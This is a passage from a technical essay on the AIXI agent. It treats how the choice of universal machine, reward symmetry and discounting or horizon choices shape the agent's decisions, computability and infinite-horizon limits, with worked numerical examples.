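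The "smallest" universal machine is defined only relative to a measure of size, such as the number of states of a Turing machine or the number of bits in a lambda calculus program. Measuring each machine in its own language, by the length of the program with which it simulates itself, doesn't rule out contrived machines. In one of his proofs, Müller uses a machine $V$ that reads one bit and then runs the rest of its input on $V$ itself if the bit is 0, or on some universal machine $U$ if it is 1. $V$ needs only one bit to simulate itself, however contrived $U$ is.

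Even a very simple language contains arbitrary details. Lambda calculus usually represents "true" by the function that returns the first of two inputs and "false" by the function that returns the second. In Tromp's code these are 0000110 and 000010. "True" is one bit longer, so a program with "true" in one place gets half the weight of an otherwise identical program with "false" there. This factor of two comes from a coding convention, not a judgment about the world, but it can reverse a close decision.

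An advantage of the proposal is that admitting only the smallest machine would normally exclude dogmatic machines, because in a fixed language a dogmatic machine normally takes more bits to describe than the machine it modifies. The proposal doesn't settle how AIXI would behave on the smallest machine, where environments that punish any departure from a simple policy may also have fairly short programs.

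### Symmetry between reward and punishment

One could also require that the machine not favour reward over punishment. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) let rewards range from −1 to 1 and prove that there are universal machines on which every environment has a mirror image with the same observations, the opposite rewards and the same weight. Exchanging rewards and punishments therefore leaves the mixture unchanged. An agent that ignores its rewards acts identically in an environment and its mirror image, so if it earns $v$ in one it earns $-v$ in the other. These values cancel, giving the agent a Legg-Hutter score of 0.

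This symmetry weakens the dogmatic prior but doesn't eliminate it. The threat of reward −1 forever is balanced by its mirror image, the promise of reward 1 forever, but a reward of 0 is its own mirror image. Let $\xi$ be a symmetric mixture, and let $\nu$ copy $\xi$ while the agent takes action 0 but give reward 0 forever once it takes any other action. The policy of always taking action 0 doesn't depend on rewards, so $\nu$ is its own mirror image, and a mixture with about 99% of its weight on $\nu$ and 1% on $\xi$ is still symmetric.

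Suppose the agent has taken action 0 for long enough to expect an average reward of 0.3 from continuing. Any other action is worth at most about 0.01, because $\nu$ keeps its weight and gives no reward after a deviation. The agent therefore stays with action 0, even if action 1 would in fact bring 0.9.

Requiring symmetry between actions would be worse. If swapping actions 0 and 1 throughout a history never changed $\xi$, both first actions would have the same value, and AIXI's first decision would always be a tie. If swapping them separately in each cycle also left $\xi$ unchanged, $\xi$ would be the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. Each symmetry therefore needs its own justification, based on what the symbols mean.

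### Whether machine dependence is a defect

In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity" and describes science as the application of Occam's razor. Leike and Hutter later took a different position, citing Sunehag and Hutter's *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014) for the view that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

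A defender of AIXI can accept this and reply that a relative theory may still be precise. Once someone fixes $U$, the horizon and the interface spaces, the formula determines every action except when actions tie, and any Bayesian agent has to get its prior from somewhere. This is a good defence of AIXI as a definition, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the definition picks out one agent.

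Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's prior does not justify Occam's razor. The usual definition feeds the machine fair coin flips, so shorter programs get more weight. But other computable sources of random input produce the same class of universal mixtures, and with them a program's weight need not depend on its length in this way. Dominance guarantees good predictions in the long run, and it requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Sterkenburg adds that arguments for one machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions that help a learner in some situations and hurt it in others.

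One objection to this is that dominance explains only why the predictor eventually succeeds. The number of errors it makes first depends on the weight of the true hypothesis, and few hypotheses can have large weights, since at most 128 can have a weight of 1/128 or more. Every prior must therefore favour some hypotheses, and a preference for short programs is one way to choose them. This gives simplicity a role, but it also supports Sterkenburg's main point, because the favoured hypotheses help only if they resemble what the predictor meets, and whether they do depends on the machine.

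Some evidence suggests that ordinary measures of simplicity agree more than the theory guarantees. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) reports that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The paper measures simplicity with a standard compression algorithm, and other complexity measures give similar results. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but reads it as the discovery of one useful bias, not as support for a universal one. Mingard and colleagues say that the philosophical question is still open.

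Supporters of the prior commonly reply to the objection that it depends on the machine by saying that all such priors converge as data accumulate, and to the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they cannot give both replies, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. For a predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip, this can be the sequence of all zeros. The predictor gives the complete sequence probability zero, while another approximation may give it a positive probability. Two such predictors can disagree forever, and shared evidence can drive them towards maximal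 disagreement. Admitting only approximations that converge to one another would avoid this, but all of them would then rule out some computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior is not supposed to do.

Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior such as $\xi$, since it can only represent and act on a computable one. Neth grants that the problem would be solved if the agent's real probabilities were those of $\xi$ and the approximations were only tools for calculating. Giving the approximation more and more computing time doesn't help. As Sterkenburg notes, if a computable rule decides when to stop calculating and predict, the whole procedure is itself a computable predictor.

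Unlike Solomonoff's supporters, AIXI's supporters can't dismiss the choice of universal machine by arguing that it stops mattering in the long run. Even with unlimited computation, two universal mixtures converge only in what they predict will follow the actions the agent takes.

### What data and background knowledge can settle

Recent work helps to separate what depends on the machine from what does not. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider statistical models with continuous parameters. They construct a single program that picks a region of the parameter space at random and narrows it step by step as it prints more data. The probability that this program gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own, averaged over its parameters. Since $\xi$ dominates the program, they obtain an upper bound on the log loss of $\xi$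 for $n$ independent samples. Leaving out a smaller term that only improves it, the bound is

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})\;\le\; nL_n+\lambda\ln n+C .$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss of the best parameter, and $C$ stays bounded with high probability as $n$ grows. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the model's effective complexity, and for well-behaved models it is half the number of parameters. The universal machine doesn't affect $\lambda$, only $C$, which includes the length of the program.

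How much this helps depends on the size of the model. With two parameters and a million samples, the machine-independent term $\lambda\ln n$ is about 14, while a 300-bit compiler can add 208 to $C$. The machine-independent term would reach 208 only after about $10^{90}$ samples. With a thousand parameters and a million samples, it is about 6,900, so the compiler matters little. The result is an upper bound for prediction and doesn't cover environments with actions.

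If data can outweigh the choice of machine, perhaps one could give AIXI extensive background knowledge, or a long period of early experience, before it makes any important decision. This works well for two environments that make different predictions about that record. Suppose the machine puts the true environment 300 bits behind a rival, and the true environment predicts every symbol of the record with certainty. If the rival gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, the two have equal weight after 300 symbols. If it gives each a probability of 0.9, they have equal weight after about 1,970.

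Giving the agent a library to read does not overcome the dogmatic prior, because the hostile environment $\nu$ copies $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent follows $\pi$ while it reads, $\nu$ gives every page the same probability as $\xi$ does, so the weight of $\nu$ does not change. This holds even if the library describes thousands of agents that deviated from $\pi$ and came to no harm, since $\nu$ predicts only that this agent's first deviation will end all reward, and nothing in the library contradicts that.

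The record would have to include forbidden actions by the agent itself. If its designers make it act at random for a thousand cycles, and it receives a reward after breaking the rule, $\nu$ is ruled out at once. But supplying such a record is a way of choosing a machine. For every environment, $\xi$ contains another that first reproduces the percepts in the record and then behaves like the original. After the record, $\xi$ is therefore still a universal mixture, up to a constant factor, and some universal machine would have produced the same behaviour without any record.

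No fixed record protects against every machine. Someone who knows that the random phase lasts a thousand cycles can build a machine on which $\nu$ copies $\xi$ throughout that phase, whatever the agent does, and enforces $\pi$ only afterwards. Describing the delay takes only a few more bits. Sterkenburg makes a related point about Kolmogorov complexity. For any two fixed machines, the difference between a sequence's two complexities becomes negligible per symbol as the sequence grows, but for any fixed sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. Similarly, background knowledge can correct for a machine chosen without regard to the record, provided the record contains the actions that matter.

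## How the choice of horizon changes what the agent does

Experience cannot correct for a badly chosen horizon, because the horizon is part of the agent's goal. The choice of universal machine instead affects the agent's beliefs, so experience can sometimes correct for a bad choice. Even the informed agent AI$\mu$ needs a horizon.

Suppose an agent has a job that pays 0.5 per cycle. At any time it can start a training course that pays nothing for 1,000 cycles, after which it earns 1 per cycle forever. An agent that counts the next 1,500 cycles equally expects 750 from the job and 500 from the course, so it keeps the job. One that counts the next 3,000 cycles equally expects 1,500 from the job and 2,000 from the course, so it starts the course. On the history that the first agent produces, the two disagree in every cycle, and more learning can't change this because both already know everything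 about the environment.

To compare horizons, let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward of cycle $t$. (The $k$ is a label, not a power.) In cycle $k$ the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t\ge k} d^k_t\,r_t .$$

If the weights don't change as the agent gets older, one can write $\gamma_t$ for $d^k_t$ and, as before, $\Gamma_k$ for the total weight from cycle $k$ onwards. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, define the effective horizon as the number of cycles that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of this remaining weight:

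$$H_k(\varepsilon):=\min\{H:\Gamma_{k+H}/\Gamma_k\le\varepsilon\}.$$

| Option | Weight of $r_t$ in cycle $k$ | Number to choose | Effective horizon at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t\le m$, otherwise 0 | $m$ | 99% of the cycles left |
| Moving window | 1 if $t<k+h$, otherwise 0 | $h$ | 99% of $h$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma$ | 459 cycles for $\gamma=0.99$ |
| Power law | $t^{-\beta}$, or $1/(t(t+1))$ | $\beta$ | $99k$ cycles for $1/(t(t+1))$ |
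| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | none, apart from $U$ | Grows faster than any computable function |

### A fixed lifetime and a moving window

The original AIXI formula uses a fixed lifetime $m$. With $m=10{,}000$, the agent in the example starts the course in cycle 1. If the course first becomes available in cycle 8,500, only 1,501 cycles remain, so the agent keeps its job.

A fixed lifetime $m$ is the right choice for a designer who knows how long the agent will run. Hutter points out that designers usually don't know, because how long they let an agent run depends on how well it performs. They can avoid the question by setting $m$ to an enormous number with a short description, such as Hutter's example of $2^{2^{16}}$. But an undiscounted agent gives a reward the same weight in every cycle up to $m$, so it may put off its reward until long after people have stopped observing it.

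With a moving window, the agent counts the next $h$ rewards in each cycle, much as many chess programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. This seems to avoid the need for a final date. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, use a small stopping problem to show what can go wrong. The agent may stop once, and stopping in cycle $t$ brings a reward of $t/(t+1)$, so the offers are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. There are no other rewards.

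With $h=2$, the agent in cycle 1 can have 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next cycle, so it plans to wait once and then stop. In cycle 2, the window has moved to include the 3/4 available in cycle 3, so the agent waits again. It waits in every cycle and so earns nothing.

A longer window doesn't help. Even with $h$ equal to a million, the agent always plans to stop in the last cycle of its window, but the window moves forward every cycle, so the agent never stops. An agent with $h=1$ does better, since it has no reason to wait and takes $1/2$ at once. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 waits until cycle 100, stops and receives $100/101$, about 0.99.

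In the AIXI formula, the agent's plans can become inconsistent over time if the horizon $m$ depends on the current cycle. The inner maxima in cycle $k$ are computed as if the agent will keep counting rewards up to $m_k$, but in the next cycle it counts them up to $m_{k+1}$ and may prefer a different plan. Lattimore and Hutter say that this rarely causes serious problems for game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

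### Time consistency

A discount is time-consistent if the weights of every cycle lead to the same optimal policies in every environment. An agent with such a discount never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount has this property exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k>0$ with

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k .$$

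In other words, the agent may rescale its weights as it gets older, but it may not change their ratios. One direction of the proof is immediate, because multiplying all values by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged. For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward in cycle $t_1$ and a reward in cycle $t_2$, with sizes that make it indifferent under the weights of cycle 1. If the ratio of the two weights were different in cycle $k$, the agent would strictly prefer one of the rewards in that cycle. A slight change to one of the rewards would then give it opposite preferences in cycles 1 and $k$.

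By the theorem, a discount that depends only on the delay $t-k$ must be geometric to be consistent. The weight $d^2_{t+1}$ equals $d^1_t$, because both have a delay of $t-1$, and the theorem says it also equals $\alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by $\alpha_2$. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955. Many more discounts are consistent if the weights may depend on the agent's age. Any sequence $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots$ works if the agent keeps using it, and a fixed lifetime is the simplest example.

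Human preferences often violate the condition. Many people would rather have \$50 in three years and three weeks than \$20 in three years, but would rather have \$20 now than \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, reproduces this reversal because the weights fall steeply at first and slowly later.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for such reversals in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. In each cycle it could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step path that gave a reward of 1,000 at the end and nothing before. With hyperbolic discounting and $\kappa=1.8$, the agent planned in each of the 200 cycles to take the 4 now and start the path in the next cycle. It received a total reward of 792,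 whereas an agent that kept to the path received 33,000.

The hyperbolic formula can produce this behaviour, but not at $\kappa=1.8$. At that value, setting out at once is worth about $1000/10=100$ and waiting one cycle about $4+1000/11.8\approx89$, so an exact planner would leave immediately. At $\kappa=10$ the two values are about 19.6 and 20.4, and an exact planner would postpone forever. Lamont and colleagues also found more patience at higher values of $\kappa$, although a higher $\kappa$ discounts delay more steeply. The sampling planner or its settings probably contributed to their result.

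An agent that knows its weights will change can try to plan for the change. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game and look for a policy where no single player gains by deviating. They prove that such a policy exists under the same conditions that guarantee an optimal policy. The stopping problem with $h=2$ has exactly two such policies. One stops in the first odd cycle and earns 1/2, and the other stops in the first even cycle and earns 2/3. Both avoid the worst outcome, but because there are two, $h$ alone no longer determines what the agent does.

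Small inconsistencies cause only small losses. Lattimore and Hutter bound the value that an agent loses, as judged in cycle 1, by adding up the differences between the weights it uses at different times. For the undiscounted window with $h=2$, each new cycle adds 1 to this sum, so the bound is useless. If the weights are instead $0.99^t$ and the agent ignores everything more than 458 cycles ahead, the differences add up to at most about 2 per cent of the total weight. In the stopping problem this agent does stop, because the discount eventually outweighs the small increase in the offer.

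### Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each cycle of delay. A designer might justify this by supposing that the agent survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$. The remaining weight is $\Gamma_k=\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, so $\Gamma_{k+H}/\Gamma_k=\gamma^H$. For $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon at the 1 per cent level is therefore 459 cycles at every age, as found earlier for this value of $\gamma$.

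In the stopping problem, the agent compares the values $0.99^t\cdot t/(t+1)$, which rise until cycle 9, are equal in cycles 9 and 10, and fall afterwards. It therefore stops in cycle 9 or 10 and earns 0.9 or about 0.91. It refuses the training course at any age, because rewards 1,000 cycles away have only 0.00004 of the weight of present ones. An agent takes the course only if $\gamma^{1000}\ge\tfrac12$, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.9993.

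Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, argues that geometric discounting only appears to avoid an arbitrary horizon. A discount factor $\gamma$ sets a time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, and for every such scale some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The factor is also meaningful only relative to the length of a cycle, which matters if designers split one action into several.

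The limited time scale can also lead an agent choosing among slot machines to settle on an inferior one, because the benefit of further experiments comes too late to count for much. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this problem, but in the limit it leads to the same difficulties as letting $m$ go to infinity without discounting. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee that AIXI learns enough, since Laurent Orseau's negative results on learning cover all computable horizon functions.

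### Power-law discounting

Power-law discounting makes the agent more patient as it gets older. The simplest case uses the weights $1/(t(t+1))$. Each weight equals $1/t-1/(t+1)$, so the sum from cycle $k$ onwards collapses to $\Gamma_k=1/k$. The fraction left after $H$ more cycles is

$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+H}}{\Gamma_k}=\frac{k}{k+H},$$

which falls to 1 per cent at $H=99k$. In cycle 10 the agent's effective horizon is 990 cycles, and in cycle 1,000 it is 99,000. These weights are time-consistent because the weight of each cycle never changes. What changes is the share of the remaining weight that lies far ahead.

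If the training course is available from the start, the agent keeps its job until cycle 2,414 and then starts the course. Delaying the course by one cycle gains 0.5 reward now and loses 1 a thousand cycles later, so the agent starts once the weight on the later reward is at least half the weight on the present one. It can foresee this from cycle 1 and never has reason to change the plan.

A long effective horizon doesn't by itself make an agent patient. In cycle 1 of the stopping problem, the effective horizon is already 99 cycles, but the current cycle carries half of the total weight, so the agent takes the first offer of 1/2. If the same offers begin in cycle 1,000, the agent waits for the twenty-second and earns $22/23$, about 0.96. An agent with geometric discounting would take the ninth or tenth offer in both cases.

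Hutter finds the linear growth appealing because people aged $k$ years seem to plan for perhaps the next $k$ years. Linear growth avoids a fixed time scale, but the designer must still choose the exponent. At the 1 per cent level, the effective horizon is about 9 times the agent's age for $t^{-3}$ and about 10,000 times for $t^{-1.5}$. In 2003 Hutter thought that a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but he was uncomfortable with building in any such limit.

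Lamont and colleagues also tested an agent with the weights $t^{-1.01}$. It took the reward of 4 for about 100 cycles, then sometimes followed the path to the reward of 1,000, and finally always followed it. They attribute this to the growing horizon. But in cycle 1 the delayed reward has a weighted value of $1000\cdot6^{-1.01}\approx164$, compared with about 10 for taking the 4 six times. An agent that maximised the weighted sum exactly would follow the path to the 1,000 from the start, so the weights alone can't explain the first 100 cycles.

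In one sense, the choice of discount stops mattering in the long run. Hutter fixes a sequence of rewards and compares two limits: the average reward over the first $m$ cycles as $m$ grows, and the discounted value in cycle $k$, divided by $\Gamma_k$, as $k$ grows. If both limits exist, they are equal for every discount whose weights have a finite sum and never increase.

Either limit may fail to exist. If the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average tends to 1/2. The discounted value under the weights $1/(t(t+1))$ also tends to 1/2, because their effective horizon always covers many runs. Under geometric discounting, the runs eventually outgrow the effective horizon, so the value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted value converges if the effective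 horizon grows faster than linearly.

Hutter's theorem compares the average and discounted values of the same reward sequence, but agents with different discounts may earn different rewards. In the training example, an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ earns 0.5 per cycle forever, while one with $\gamma=0.9999$ eventually earns 1 per cycle. The average and discounted values agree in the limit for each agent, but the agents still act differently.

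### Hutter's universal discount

Hutter preferred the universal discount $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $t$. The weights sum to at most one. Most are below $1/t$, but none is below a fixed multiple of $1/(t\log^2 t)$. Some extremely large numbers have very short programs, so a noticeable share of the weight always lies far in the future, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function of the agent's age.

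The main attraction is that other discounts can be imitated by scaling the rewards. Let $\gamma_t$ be any computable discount with a finite sum. Then there is a constant $c>0$ with $c\,\gamma_t\le2^{-K(t)}$ for every $t$, just as the universal mixture dominates every environment in it. Before paying the reward $r_t$, the designer multiplies it by $c\,\gamma_t/2^{-K(t)}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent then multiplies the result by $2^{-K(t)}$, and the outcome is

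$$2^{-K(t)}\cdot\frac{c\,\gamma_t}{2^{-K(t)}}\,r_t=c\,\gamma_t\,r_t .$$

The common factor $c$ doesn't affect any decision, so the agent behaves as if its discount were $\gamma_t$. Scaling rewards can therefore make a far-sighted agent act short-sightedly. It can't in general do the reverse, because the required factor grows without limit as the delay increases, but rewards must stay bounded. For an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ to treat a reward 1,000 cycles away like a present one, the designer would have to multiply that reward by about 23,000.

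Even the easier direction has two practical obstacles. The scaling factor contains $K(t)$, which no program can compute for all $t$, and a finite set of rewards can't represent factors that become arbitrarily small.

The universal discount has no numerical parameter like $m$ or $\gamma$, but it depends on the universal machine, because $K(t)$ is a program length on $U$. With a 300-bit compiler, changing the machine could alter the relative weights of two cycles by a very large factor, and in the training example a factor of two is enough to change the decision.

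The weights also rise and fall irregularly. On an ordinary machine the number $2^{1000}$ has a short program, whereas almost every number between $2^{999}$ and $2^{1000}$ needs a program of roughly 1,000 bits. The agent would therefore rather receive a reward in cycle $2^{1000}$ than in almost any cycle between $2^{999}$ and $2^{1000}$, even though those cycles come sooner. Hutter's theorem on average and discounted reward doesn't apply here, because it requires weights that never increase.

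The choice of discount also affects which theorems have been proved for related agents. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results on AIQI from geometric discounting to time-consistent discounts that decay faster than a geometric sequence. Its proof uses a fixed planning length $H$ that covers the effective horizon at every age, and no such $H$ exists for power-law or universal discounting.

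### When an optimal policy exists

All these agents are supposed to follow an optimal policy, so one has to prove that such a policy exists. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for every environment if the weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

As in the argument about imitating policies, two policies that act alike for long enough have nearly the same value, so value is a continuous function of the policy. The action and percept sets are finite, so there are only finitely many ways to act in any given number of cycles, which makes the space of policies compact. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so some policy has the highest value.

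The weights matter in the stopping problem, which has no optimal policy if every reward counts fully and there is no last cycle. The reason is the same as in the earlier button example. With infinitely many actions, a similar problem can arise within a single cycle, and the agent may have to settle for a policy whose value is within some $\varepsilon$ of the supremum.

Lattimore and Hutter also allow weights with an infinite sum in environments where the expected value of the distant future shrinks to zero, uniformly over all policies. One could then drop the discount and let the environment determine how much delay matters. AIXI would need a different class of environments for this, because the usual class includes some that give a reward of 1 forever.

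### How the horizon affects computability

The horizon also affects how far AIXI is from being computable. Leike and Hutter measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. Level 1 contains the computable problems, and level 2 contains the limit-computable ones, which a program can solve by revising its guesses. Level 3 contains those that a program could solve in the same way with an oracle for the halting problem, and level 4 requires a stronger oracle.

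AIXI with a single fixed lifetime $m$ is computable, because a finite table can list everything an optimal agent does, and some program contains that table, even if nobody knows which program. Leike and Hutter get a more useful classification by asking for one procedure that takes $m$ as an input and returns the policy.

With discounting, the agent's choice depends on how value is defined when the environment may end the interaction. Hutter's 2005 book used an iterative definition, which takes the limit of the expected reward over histories that last until cycle $m$. In the limit, a reward counts only if the interaction never ends. A recursive definition counts each reward when the agent receives it, even if the interaction later ends. Suppose one action brings reward 1 and ends the interaction, while another brings 0.01 and lets the interaction continue forever without further reward. An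 agent using the iterative definition chooses the second action, because the reward of 1 doesn't count.

Leike and Hutter proved these upper bounds:

| Agent | Lifetime $m$ as input | Discounting, recursive value | Discounting, iterative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI$\mu$, exactly optimal | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| AI$\mu$, $\varepsilon$-optimal | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
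| AIXI, $\varepsilon$-optimal | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

In every case, accepting a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value lowers the level by one, because ties no longer matter. The bounds for AI$\mu$ assume that the environment always produces another percept and that the discount is computable, so they don't cover the universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$. The bounds for AIXI cover it because they require only a discount that a program can approximate from below.

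Under the recursive definition, discounting makes AIXI no harder to compute than a finite lifetime does. Rewards are non-negative, so the value can only rise as more cycles are counted, and a program can approximate it from below. Under the iterative definition, counting another cycle can also lower the value, because some histories may end at that cycle and their earlier rewards then no longer count. A program can therefore no longer approximate the value from below, which puts AIXI one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter recommend the recursive definition partly for this reason.

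Leike and Hutter's lower bounds for AIXI are less general than their upper bounds, because most of them hold only for a specially built universal machine. To show that $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI with recursive value can be as hard as the halting problem, they construct an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ until the agent has observed $n$ ones followed by a zero. One action then gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the $n$th program halts; otherwise the environment produces no further percepts.

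Leike and Hutter blend $\nu$ into the mixture as $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac18\xi$. The better of the two actions then leads by at least 1/8, whatever $\xi$ contributes. Any agent within 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose correctly for every $n$, so its actions reveal which programs halt. For exact AIXI with recursive value, the known lower bound is also only the halting problem. With discounting and iterative value, other specially built machines raise the lower bound by one level, for both exact and $\varepsilon$-optimal agents. They could not extend these bounds to every version of AIXI without further assumptions about the machine.

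A weaker result holds for every universal machine. If the discount weight never runs out, exactly optimal AIXI is not computable. Suppose its policy $\pi$ were computable. Then some computable environment $\mu$ gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and reward 1 forever after its first deviation. While the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$, its estimate of its future reward tends to zero, because its predictions for the actions it takes become accurate. But $\mu$ has a fixed positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture and assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so deviating always has an estimated value of at least $w_\mu$. Eventually this exceeds the estimated value of following $\pi$, so $\pi$ is not optimal, which is a contradiction.

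## Why the infinite-horizon limit fails for the universal environment

A designer who wants to avoid choosing a horizon or a discount could try letting the last counted cycle $m$ go to infinity. Hutter wrote in 2009 that this is possible for some special classes of environments. He added, without explaining why, that the universal environment belongs to none of them.

Fix a history, and let $V_m(a)$ be the highest expected total reward up to cycle $m$ that the agent can get if its next action is $a$. As $m$ grows, these totals may grow without limit, but the agent only needs to know which is larger. With two actions, the choice depends on the lead

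$$D(m) := V_m(0)-V_m(1).$$

The infinite-horizon limit exists if the same action is best for every large enough $m$, for instance when $D(m)$ eventually stays positive. Hutter calls environments with this property farsighted. The limit therefore exists for AIXI exactly when $\xi$, treated as an environment, is farsighted.

### Environments in which a long horizon is harmless

The easiest case is an environment that consists of independent episodes, such as a series of chess games with a fixed number of moves. Nothing that happens in one episode affects the percepts in another. Suppose the current episode ends in cycle $n$, and let $C_m$ be the highest expected reward from cycle $n+1$ to cycle $m$. Since later episodes don't depend on the current one, $C_m$ is the same number whatever the agent does now. Therefore

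$$V_m(a)=V_n(a)+C_m\qquad\text{for every } m\ge n .$$

Adding the same number to the value of every action doesn't change which action ranks highest, so the best action stays the same once $m$ covers the current episode. If no episode lasts longer than $l$ cycles, an agent that looks $l$ cycles ahead acts as it would with any longer horizon.

The proof requires episodes whose lengths don't depend on the agent. If a quick win lets the next game start sooner, the current moves affect how many games fit before cycle $m$, and $C_m$ is no longer constant. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, suggests padding short games with empty cycles so that all games have the same length.

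In sequence prediction, the best guess for an agent that knows $\mu$ is the most probable next symbol, whatever the horizon, because its guesses don't affect the symbols.

In a Markov environment, the probability of the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. Each observation therefore describes the complete situation, like the position on a chessboard. Environments that depend on the last $n$ cycles, for some fixed $n$, also count as Markov, because we can treat those $n$ cycles as a single observation.

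Many Markov environments have permanent traps, so the theory of infinite-horizon control usually adds a condition that rules them out. A Markov process without actions is ergodic if it can get from every situation to every other and the possible times between visits to a situation are not all multiples of some number greater than one. Legg calls a Markov environment ergodic if at least one policy turns it into such a process. In an ergodic environment, an agent can recover from any mistake.

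Hutter cites Dimitri Bertsekas's work on dynamic programming for what happens in the well-behaved cases. Suppose there are finitely many situations, and let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that $s'$ comes next. Under suitable conditions there are a number $g$ and a function $b$ with

$$g+b(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\Big].$$

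Here $g$ is the best possible average reward per cycle, and $b(s)$ measures how much starting in situation $s$ adds to the agent's total reward. If there are no periodic effects, the best total reward over $n$ cycles approaches $n g+b(s)$ plus a constant. The term $n g$ is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the lead $D(m)$, which therefore converges. If one action is strictly best in the equation, the agent takes it for every large enough $m$.

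Researchers call results of this kind turnpike theorems. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) states the classical version for discounted Markov environments with finitely many situations and actions. There is a number $K^*$ such that an agent with $T>K^*$ cycles left chooses actions that are optimal for an infinite horizon until the last $K^*$ cycles, when the approaching end starts to affect its behaviour. The paper also proves a version without discounting.

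Periodic effects can prevent the action from settling, even in an ergodic environment. Consider an agent that moves between three situations, $S$, $P$ and $Q$:

| Situation | Options |
|---|---|
| $S$ | Action 0: reward 1, go to $Q$. Action 1: reward 0.6, go to $P$ |
| $P$ | Action 0: reward 1, go to $Q$. Action 1: reward 0, go to $S$ |
| $Q$ | Either action: reward 0, go to $P$ |

With one cycle left, the best choice in $S$ is action 0, which earns 1, while action 1 earns 0.6. With two cycles left, action 1 is better, because it earns $0.6+1=1.6$ while action 0 earns $1+0=1$. With three left, action 0 earns 2 and action 1 earns 1.6. However many cycles remain, action 0 leads by 0.4 if the number is odd, and action 1 leads by 0.6 if it is even.

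This environment is ergodic by Legg's definition. An agent that acts at random can get from any situation to any other, and it can return to $P$ after two or three cycles. The limit doesn't exist, but this hardly matters, because choosing the wrong action in $S$ reduces the total reward by at most 0.6.

Small random delays remove the effect. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) calls an environment strongly aperiodic if every action has some chance of leaving the situation unchanged, and notes that a simple transformation gives any Markov environment this property without changing its best average reward. In such an environment, an agent that replans after every action comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward if it plans far enough ahead. With delays, the odd and even cases in the example would merge, and the agent in $S$ would settle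 on action 1.

Hutter also defines a broader class, the forgetful environments. An environment is forgetful if, for every fixed $l$, the first $l$ cycles eventually stop affecting its predictions, given everything that has happened since. Every environment made of independent episodes is forgetful, and so is every Markov environment, because its last observation contains all the relevant information. The example with three situations is also forgetful, so forgetfulness doesn't guarantee that the limit exists.

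### The universal mixture belongs to none of these classes

Even if every environment the agent considers consists of independent episodes, a mixture of them usually does not, because what the agent learns in one episode is useful in the next. Suppose slot machine $A$ always pays 0.6, while machine $B$ either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent assigns probability 0.2 to $B$ paying 1. If the agent knew what $B$ paid, each cycle would be a separate episode and the horizon wouldn't matter.

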